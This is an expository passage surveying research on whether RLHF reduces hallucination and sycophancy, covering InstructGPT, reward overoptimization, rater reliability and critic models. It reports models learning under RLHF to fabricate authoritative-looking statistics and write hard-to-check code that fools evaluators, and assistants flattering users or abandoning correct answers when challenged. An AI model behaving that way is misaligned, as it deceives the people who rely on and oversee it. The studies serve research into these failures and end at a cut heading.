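InstructGPT invented things about half as often as GPT-3 but more than twice as often as the supervised model. The researchers put the first comparison in their summary of results. Chip Huyen drew attention to the second in a widely read 2023 essay on RLHF and concluded that the method had made hallucination worse. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first covers both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the second covers only reinforcement learning. On this measure, supervised fine-tuning removed about four fifths of the inventions, and reinforcement learning then brought back more than a quarter of them.

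The right baseline depends on what counts as human feedback. Contractors wrote the example answers for the supervised stage, so a defender could credit that stage's gain to human involvement. Human preferences also influenced the supervised model, because Ouyang and colleagues chose its final version by its score under the reward model. But only the rise from 7.8% to 17.2% is relevant to whether people's comparisons of answers reduce hallucination.

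GPT-3 is also a weak baseline. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced four more requests of the same kind, such as explaining the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. A model that continues a prompt this way will add much to a summary that isn't in the source, and labelers will mark it as hallucination. Some of the 41% therefore probably reflects a failure to do the task at all. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for the InstructGPT models probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the preference comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results, but that comparison measured which answers people preferred, not how often the models hallucinated.

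The argument that reinforcement learning made hallucination worse has weaknesses too. Labelers tick one box if an answer contains any invention, so a longer answer has more chances to be marked. Suppose each sentence has a 2.7% chance of containing an invention, independently of the others. An answer of three sentences then has a 7.9% chance of containing at least one, and an answer of seven sentences has a 17.4% chance. These lengths are hypothetical, but a change of that size would produce almost all of the difference between the supervised model and InstructGPT without making any single sentence less reliable. The longer answers would still be worse for a user who needs the entire summary to be free of inventions.

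The box also covers true additions, such as Dulce's name in the summary of Afonso's biography. InstructGPT may have added more background than the supervised model did, some of it correct. Adding correct background is a fault in a summary, but it doesn't misinform the reader.

The measure also covers little of what people used the models for. In the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type, summarization made up 4.2%, closed question answering 2.6% and extraction 1.9%. Tasks with a source text come to about 15% even when rewriting, at 6.6%, is included. Open question answering, where a model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining, made up 12.4%, and the closed-domain box doesn't apply to it. The main results also pool the rates over models that differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred, because there were too few ratings to report each size separately.

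The study does show that labelers can prefer a model that is less faithful to its sources. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, although the RLHF models made up more information on closed-domain tasks. The preference figure covers all kinds of prompts, most of them creative or open-ended, so it doesn't prove that labelers liked the inventions, only that the inventions didn't stop them from preferring InstructGPT overall.

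### Questions that invite a false answer

The two stages had the opposite effects on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans that tempt a model to repeat a common misconception. As the table shows, supervised fine-tuning lowered the TruthfulQA score slightly and reinforcement learning doubled it. The evidence on reinforcement learning is therefore mixed, because it improved the TruthfulQA score but made the summaries worse.

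The size of the TruthfulQA gain is less clear than the table suggests. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they called the improvements "small but significant". For the conference version, they changed "about twice as often" to "more often" and thanked Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains. Human evaluators still found an improvement, except that the smallest InstructGPT model, trained with pretraining text mixed in, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

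TruthfulQA also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage by including some questions chosen because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly. InstructGPT's lead was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the remaining questions, so the selection explains little of it. In another test, the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. The RLHF models tended to follow this instruction at the expense of being informative, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood with confidence. Part of the improvement from RLHF was therefore in following instructions to be cautious, which helps only when the prompt includes them.

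A model can score better on TruthfulQA without gaining new knowledge. Both the myth and its correction appear many times in most models' pretraining data, so the training on feedback only has to shift the model towards the correction. OpenAI described RLHF as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, with little capacity to teach it new ones. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

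InstructGPT still sometimes accepted a question's false premise, a failure that wasn't due to missing knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set contained few such prompts and that the models didn't generalise well to them.

### Repeating the comparison on open models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four publicly available models after each stage of training: three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They used about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. They first trained each model to imitate the answers people had preferred, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO, so both methods started from the same model and used the same general-purpose preferences.

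Li and colleagues then gave the models TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test with four or five options per question. Accuracy fell in every case, by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This is probably a relative decline, not a loss of 25 percentage points, because random guessing would score 20 to 25% and they elsewhere describe the change as slight.

Most of the decline came from supervised fine-tuning, before PPO or DPO began. That agrees with the small dip in OpenAI's figures at the same stage, but the doubling that followed in InstructGPT did not occur here. The experiments differ in enough ways to explain this. Contractors following OpenAI's instructions wrote InstructGPT's example answers, whereas a language model wrote the answers in Anthropic's dataset, and the people who compared them were not choosing mainly for truth. Picking an option also tests something different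 from writing an answer. Model size may matter too, because the smallest InstructGPT model was the one that failed to improve.

Li and colleagues expect the same trend in larger models, on the ground that earlier research did not find larger models inherently more trustworthy. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 in 2023 point the other way. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and a large improvement appeared after RLHF. On a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the average was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. The training made GPT-4 much better at resisting misconceptions and left its exam knowledge where it was. (It also made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.)

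GPT-4 is a less pure test of human preference than InstructGPT, however. For open-domain hallucination, OpenAI trained its reward models partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual. For closed-domain hallucination, it had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in an answer, rewrite the answer without them, and check the new version the same way. If GPT-4 found none in the new version, the two answers became a training comparison. This kind of feedback identifies the hallucination specifically, which an ordinary ranking of two answers doesn't do.

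The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models after every stage of training, so readers can see what preference training adds on its own. Its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families, both first released in late 2024, use DPO for this step. Two useful tests it reports are TruthfulQA, in multiple-choice form, and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

| Model | Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
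|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 56.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | PopQA | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | TruthfulQA | about 49% | about 56% |
| OLMo 2 7B | PopQA | about 24% | about 24% |

As with GPT-4, these models improved clearly on misconceptions but not on plain recall. We would also expect this from the formula for the best policy, in which training reweights answers the model can already give. A language model made most of the comparisons for these families, so the results are better evidence about preference training in general than about human judgement. Accuracy counts abstentions as failures, so the PopQA figures wouldn't show whether a model had learned to admit ignorance instead of guessing.

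Differences in the preference data or the models could explain the contrast with Li and colleagues. The Anthropic comparisons date from 2022 and came from conversations with much weaker assistants. The safest reading is that preference training has no fixed effect on truthfulness, and that its effect depends on which answers are preferred in the comparisons. In newer datasets, these seem to be answers that correct a myth rather than repeat it.

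### Corrections to descriptions of images

Models that describe images are a more favourable case for human feedback, because the image serves as the source text and anyone can see whether it contains the objects described, such as a dog on a sofa. Naming objects that aren't there is called object hallucination, and it was common in the first open models that did this task.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They collected 10,000 comparisons in which raters picked the answer that contained more hallucination, so the raters were judging truth rather than general appeal. An ordinary reward model for images can misread the picture, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their reward model extra facts to check answers against, such as human-written captions of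 the image. On a test of 96 questions they designed to provoke hallucination, their model scored 60% better than the others they tried.

For RLHF-V, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected feedback on individual phrases. Annotators rewrote the wrong parts of a description and left the rest alone, instead of ranking answers, so each pair of answers differed only where the mistake was. The model then learned from these pairs through a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the changed words. Training on 1,400 annotated examples cut the original model's hallucination rate by 34.8%, and RLHF-V did better than LLaVA-RLHF with about a seventh of the data.

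Corrections address Schulman's complaint about rankings because they mark the exact words that were wrong. But we can't assume the 34.8% would hold for questions about the world, because the annotators in RLHF-V had the evidence in front of them, while someone correcting a biography of a medieval queen has to find it.

### Hallucination rates in later system cards

Developers now report hallucination in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes results from tests with web browsing switched on and prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. In these tests, the share of false claims was 26% lower for GPT-5's standard model than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for its reasoning model than for o3, the reasoning model it replaced. A language model with web access checked the claims, and people who judged the same claims agreed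 with it 75% of the time.

The other results are for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with browsing switched off. There the reasoning model gave a wrong answer to 40% of the questions, against 46% for o3, while accuracy was almost identical at 55% and 54%. So most of the improvement in the first test didn't carry over to questions that the model had to answer from memory. The small versions changed far more:

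| Small reasoning model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer small model was right slightly less often than the older one, but it was wrong only about a third as often because it had learned to decline questions, without learning more facts.

None of these falls can be credited to human feedback alone. Between o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI could have changed the pretraining data, model size, amount of reasoning and mix of rewards. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-5 to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge, but it hasn't published a version that skipped one of these steps. The same caution applies to its older claim that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucination and 29 points higher for closed-domain hallucination. To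 isolate the effect of human feedback, a developer would have to train copies of one checkpoint with and without the human comparisons, then test both on the same questions, counting wrong answers and abstentions separately.

The table below keeps the studies that isolate a stage apart from those that compare whole training runs or different models.

| Study | Baseline | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
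| *Stage isolated* | | | |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | Supervised model | Closed-domain tasks | Worse: hallucination rose from 7.8% to 17.2% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | Supervised model | TruthfulQA | Better: score rose from 20.6% to 41.3%, though automatic scoring may overstate such gains |
| Tülu 3 8B | Supervised model | TruthfulQA | Better: accuracy rose from 46.8% to 56.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Supervised model | PopQA | No change at 29.3% |
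| RLHF-V | The same model before correction training | Describing images | Better: hallucination fell by 34.8% |
| *Several stages or changes together* | | | |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 | Closed-domain tasks | Better: hallucination fell from 41% to 21% |
| Li and colleagues | Pretrained model | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Worse: accuracy fell by 25% on average, mostly in supervised fine-tuning |
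| GPT-4 | Pretrained model | TruthfulQA | Better: large improvement |
| GPT-4 | Pretrained model | Exam questions | Almost no change: 73.7% to 74.0% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Other image models | Questions about images | Better: score 60% higher |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | o3 | Typical ChatGPT prompts, with browsing | Better: share of false claims 65% lower |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | o3 | SimpleQA, no browsing | Better: wrong answers fell from 46% to 40% |

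## Can human raters recognise wrong answers?

The arithmetic for the question about Afonso's mother also applies to a large set of questions. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 60% are fabricated and 10% are "I don't know". If a rater checks every answer and scores these 1, −1 and 0, training with β = 1 changes the shares to about 72%, 19% and 9%. If the rater can't tell fabrications from facts and scores both 1, the shares become about 32%, 64% and 4%.

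Real raters fall somewhere in between, and which fabrications they miss matters as much as how many. If a rater misses half the fabrications at random, a fabrication earns 0 on average, and training cuts the fabricated share from 60% to 40%. If instead half the fabrications are clumsy and the rater catches them all, while the other half are polished and the rater misses them all, training cuts the share only to 50%, and almost nine in ten of the remaining fabrications are polished. The rater is as careful as before but now catches 12% of the model's fabrications, down from half.

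### How much checking raters do

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers was on which answer they preferred overall. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured agreement on specific kinds of error. Crowdworkers hired through the online platform Prolific marked errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, mostly written by language models. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, the lowest figure for any kind of error. Factual errors are harder to recognise than refusals because raters usually have to look something up to find them.

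Hosking and colleagues told these workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them 60 pence per pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking both for at least seven kinds of error. A separate group rated overall quality for 30 pence a pair, and a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on each. This group's instructions didn't mention facts. The researchers asked them to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with the answer as a user.

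The second group's ratings resemble the judgements used to train a reward model. Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and departures from the source text had much smaller effects. The regression could only use errors that the first group had marked, so it shows how much raters mind errors that people like them can notice.

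The workers also had trouble judging factuality separately from relevance. As an attention check, some answers came from a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true. The workers marked these answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

Raters do better with more time per claim, but not as well as one might hope. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people judge single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters could use the web for research and judged about 25 sentences an hour. They matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, with "can't confidently assess" counted as a mistake. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%.

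Taking a majority vote improves accuracy less than expected. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority should be right about 90% of the time. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that raters tend to make mistakes on the same sentences. Hiring more raters therefore removes only part of the error.

### Confident wording hides errors

Tone is one source of shared mistakes. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers who hadn't seen these instructions marked the errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

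| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, though the cautious answers had the fewest errors and the authoritative ones the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in authoritative ones.

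There were about 60 answers for each style (the experiment also varied how complex the language was), so the researchers' figures of 20.3% and 24.6% differ by only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Neither problem could easily explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Having fewer errors helps users who want to avoid being misled, but the crowdworkers did not rate the answers higher for it. Quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so a reward model trained on such scores would tend to favour a confident tone.

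### Training against evaluators who run out of time

Hosking and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with PPO and compared how well people could judge the outputs before and after this training. One task was QuALITY, a reading comprehension test in which the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other was APPS, a collection of programming problems, for which the model wrote programs.

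Wen and colleagues used evaluators who were more capable and better motivated than most crowdworkers. They hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round and paid more for correct judgements. But evaluators had only three minutes per answer on the reading task, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. On the programming task, they had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

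Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated one based on how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study. The evaluators had mostly used two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

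| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the model's outputs more correct in any of the three settings, but evaluators approved of them more often. In the first setting, evaluators judging the model's outputs after training made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

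Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' comments to see what had changed. In both reading and programming, training had removed the errors that people catch and left the rest. Before training, the reading model made up evidence that was often nonsensical, or argued for one answer and then switched to the other. After training, it stuck to its choice and supported it with invented statistics that looked authoritative. The trained programming model wrote denser code, which evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one example, the evaluator's tests found errors only in the earlier model's program, although it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%.

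Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which was the correct answer for the reading task and the full set of tests for programming. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The training algorithm was the same, which suggests that the difference came from the reward.

### What a failed replication changed

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reading model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. They used GPT-4o to check the effect, and it judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from that text. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model can't learn to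 answer correctly and the reward model can't penalise wrong answers, so training can only make the model's arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage available to both models, a newer Llama model, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. To separate the effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompt but took the full passages away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage. (The true score no longer fell as the reward rose, however, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompt.)

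Wen and colleagues defended both choices in a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and said they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text.

The reply reasonably describes some raters, but it means giving up much of the claim to have studied ordinary practice, because no careful developer would train a model on questions it can't answer. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so the evaluators' error rates stand as measurements of those particular models. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. The programming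 result is therefore the better evidence that training can exploit weak checking, although its reward came from two tests and not from people's choices. On the reading task, the two studies together come close to the worked example, since much the same training produced persuasive answers when the reward couldn't reflect the facts and accurate ones when it could.

### What the reward model passes on

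A reward model learns whatever features predict people's choices, and length is one of the easiest to learn. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers up to the point where they became repetitive. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, explains that longer answers look more thorough and trustworthy to the average user, so training exaggerates length more easily than any other surface feature. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena with a special version of Llama 4 whose answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The public version ranked far lower when the site tested it later.

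Whether reward models can also recognise a false statement depends on the statement. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the researchers used their reward model, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, to score several answers to the question of Italy's capital. "Rome" scored highest. Adding the false nickname "City of Love" lowered the score. Adding the true nickname "Eternal City" also lowered it, though the score partly recovered once the nickname was complete. The reward model evidently had the relevant knowledge from pretraining, but Rome's nicknames are well known, and it may not recognise errors about more obscure facts, such as the mothers of Portuguese kings.

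Benchmarks try to measure this ability more broadly. *RM-Bench* (2024) had GPT-4o write correct answers to everyday questions and then insert factual errors into copies of them. People verified both versions, which left 183 pairs that differ in truth but little in style. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared inserted errors with ones that models had made on their own, and found that the natural errors were harder for reward models to spot. A high score on inserted errors may thus overstate how well a reward model would do in training, where all the errors are natural. *RewardBench 2* took its labels from GPT-4o and discarded the roughly 30% of cases where Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed, which probably removed many of the most doubtful facts.

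Rewarding models for the number of correct facts instead of for raters' preferences doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward based on such a count that rose as models padded biographies with true but irrelevant claims.

### Why more training eventually hurts

The further a policy moves from its starting point, the more it exploits the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to score every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. They used the large model's score, which they called the gold reward, to check whether the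 policies were improving by that model's standard.

The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d (a − b d)

for best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The constant a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b how strongly the reward model's mistakes pull it back down. Their values differ between the two methods.

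In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice as far. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and does not return to zero until d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold reward, though a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. The KL penalty, meant to guard against this decline, didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, show a similar rise and decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on length, and that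 correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

More comparisons should allow a developer to train further before the decline begins, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling on the average gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the comparisons provide no information about the quality of any others. The policy can therefore at most pick the best of those 2pM. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected best of many draws rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their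 number, so raising 2pM from a thousand to a million raises the upper limit from 3.7σ to 5.3σ. Increasing K beyond about log(pM) then adds risk but little gain. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape fitted the results closely.

Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model, with 70 billion parameters, in place of people, so the "true" reward in both studies is what a simulated rater prefers. The decline shows the policy moving away from the rater's preferences, not from the facts. Neither curve would show a decline if the raters trusted confident fabrications.

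### Giving raters evidence

The most direct way to help raters who can't check an answer is to give them its source. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and collected passages to support its answers. GopherCite (2022) attached verbatim quotes from web pages, and Sparrow (2022), a dialogue system, also showed evidence for factual claims. Both came from DeepMind. A question about the world then becomes partly a closed-domain task, because raters can check the answer against the supplied text. If GopherCite says Urraca was Afonso's mother but quotes a page that calls her his wife, a rater can mark the answer down without knowing Portuguese history.

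Raters judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of search-style questions and 67% of questions that need longer explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. After testing it on TruthfulQA, GopherCite's developers pointed out that a supported answer can still be false. A web page can repeat a myth, and an accurate quote can mislead out of context. Quotes can also be invented. One of the invented statistics in the study by Wen and colleagues appeared in quotation marks and convinced the evaluator who read it.

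### Marking the sentence that is wrong

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to mark the faulty parts of an answer and label the kind of fault, such as a factual error or irrelevance, instead of comparing whole answers. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault and gave rewards throughout the answer instead of once at the end. The resulting model made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences. The corrections used for RLHF-V apply the same principle to image descriptions.

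Raters still have to recognise an error before they can mark it, and Wu and colleagues made this easier by giving them relevant passages. Errors are also less common than correct statements, which makes it harder to assess a reward model meant to detect them. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), a later project, trained a reward model on sentence-level labels, about 87% of which were "correct". A model that approved every sentence would have high accuracy on such data, so the researchers scored theirs on how well it found the incorrect sentences.

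### Hiring better raters

The researchers' figures in the table on tone were several times as high as the crowdworkers', which suggests that careful checking finds many more errors. Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool of raters with training and good incentives. The evaluators Wen and colleagues hired had most of these advantages, but their skill didn't make up for a lack of time, and they accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before RLHF.

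Specialists can recognise errors without looking everything up, but only in their own field. A historian of medieval Iberia would catch the error about Urraca at once, but might know no better than a crowdworker whether a drug dose is right. Specialists also cost more, so the same budget buys fewer comparisons. By the formula from Aouad and colleagues, however, halving the number of comparisons, M, barely lowers the ceiling.

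### AI critics

Another option is to have a language model point out errors and let the rater decide. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained critic models to comment on code from ChatGPT. For naturally occurring model mistakes, people preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had labelled "flawless", although most of that data was not code. This is direct evidence that raters had accepted wrong answers as perfect when giving feedback for a commercial model.

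The critics sometimes invented bugs, which can lead a rater to reject a correct answer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

Jain and colleagues built an AI checker that searched the web for evidence on each claim, then looked for cases where people could improve on its verdicts. The checker judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority of human raters. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where it reported confidence of 62% or lower, however, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

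Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When raters saw the checker's verdict and confidence, they followed it too readily, even when it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and selected quotes, they improved without being misled, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. As raters gained practice, however, the quotes stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that steered them towards a verdict began to lower it. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings to see whether it would hallucinate less.

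## Does rewarding approval make models less honest?

Raters may approve of a wrong answer because they miss the error, but also because the answer agrees with them. Suppose a user writes that the mother of Afonso II was Urraca of Castile. The policy correctly names Dulce when asked neutrally, but it agrees with this user 30% of the time and corrects them the other 70%. If correcting scores one point more than agreeing, training with β = 1 lowers the share of agreeing answers to 14%. If agreeing scores one point more, because people dislike being corrected, the share rises to 54%. In both cases the policy still names Dulce when asked neutrally, but rewarding agreement trains it to contradict that answer more often, which makes it less honest as well as less accurate.

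### How researchers measured sycophancy

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of sycophancy. They gave models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a view, for instance on politics or philosophy, and found that the answers tended to follow the user's view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested free-form answers from five Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assistants, all trained on human feedback.

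In one test, the assistants commented on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. The researchers then repeated the request with the same text and added a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem". Comments became more positive when users said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

In another test, assistants answered a question and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Accuracy also fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer, even when they added that they were really not sure. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.

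Not all of these results show dishonesty, because a user's doubt is some evidence that an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how far a model should defer to that doubt. Their poetry test comes closer to showing dishonesty, because they first checked that each assistant could say who wrote 15 famous poems. They then attributed the poems to the wrong poets and asked the assistants to analyze them. The assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it, and one discussed John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's work.

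### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that probability, so a false answer that matches the user's beliefs gains on one feature and loses on another.

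The researchers also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared answers that agreed with answers that corrected it. To make the agreeable answers persuasive, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. The brief corrections gave no reasons, so some of this may be because the reward model gives detailed answers higher scores. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

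Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users in the prompts and had no internet access, so their mistakes may come more from not recognising a falsehood, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, than from enjoying agreement.

Studying agreement itself requires separating cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did this for three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's, Chatbot Arena's, and Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation, and its grades matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table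 gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

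Overall, raters only weakly prefer validation, and much of that preference is harmless because the user was right. This is evidence against the idea that raters simply like flattery. But the rows for contested and invalid claims show a problem in some of the data. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured validation even when the user's moral or personal claim was invalid, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured resistance.

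Arena voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own messages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic, because someone who holds a misconception will favour the answer that repeats it. The contrast in the table fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differ in their topics, their models and the instructions given to raters.

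### When training amplifies agreement

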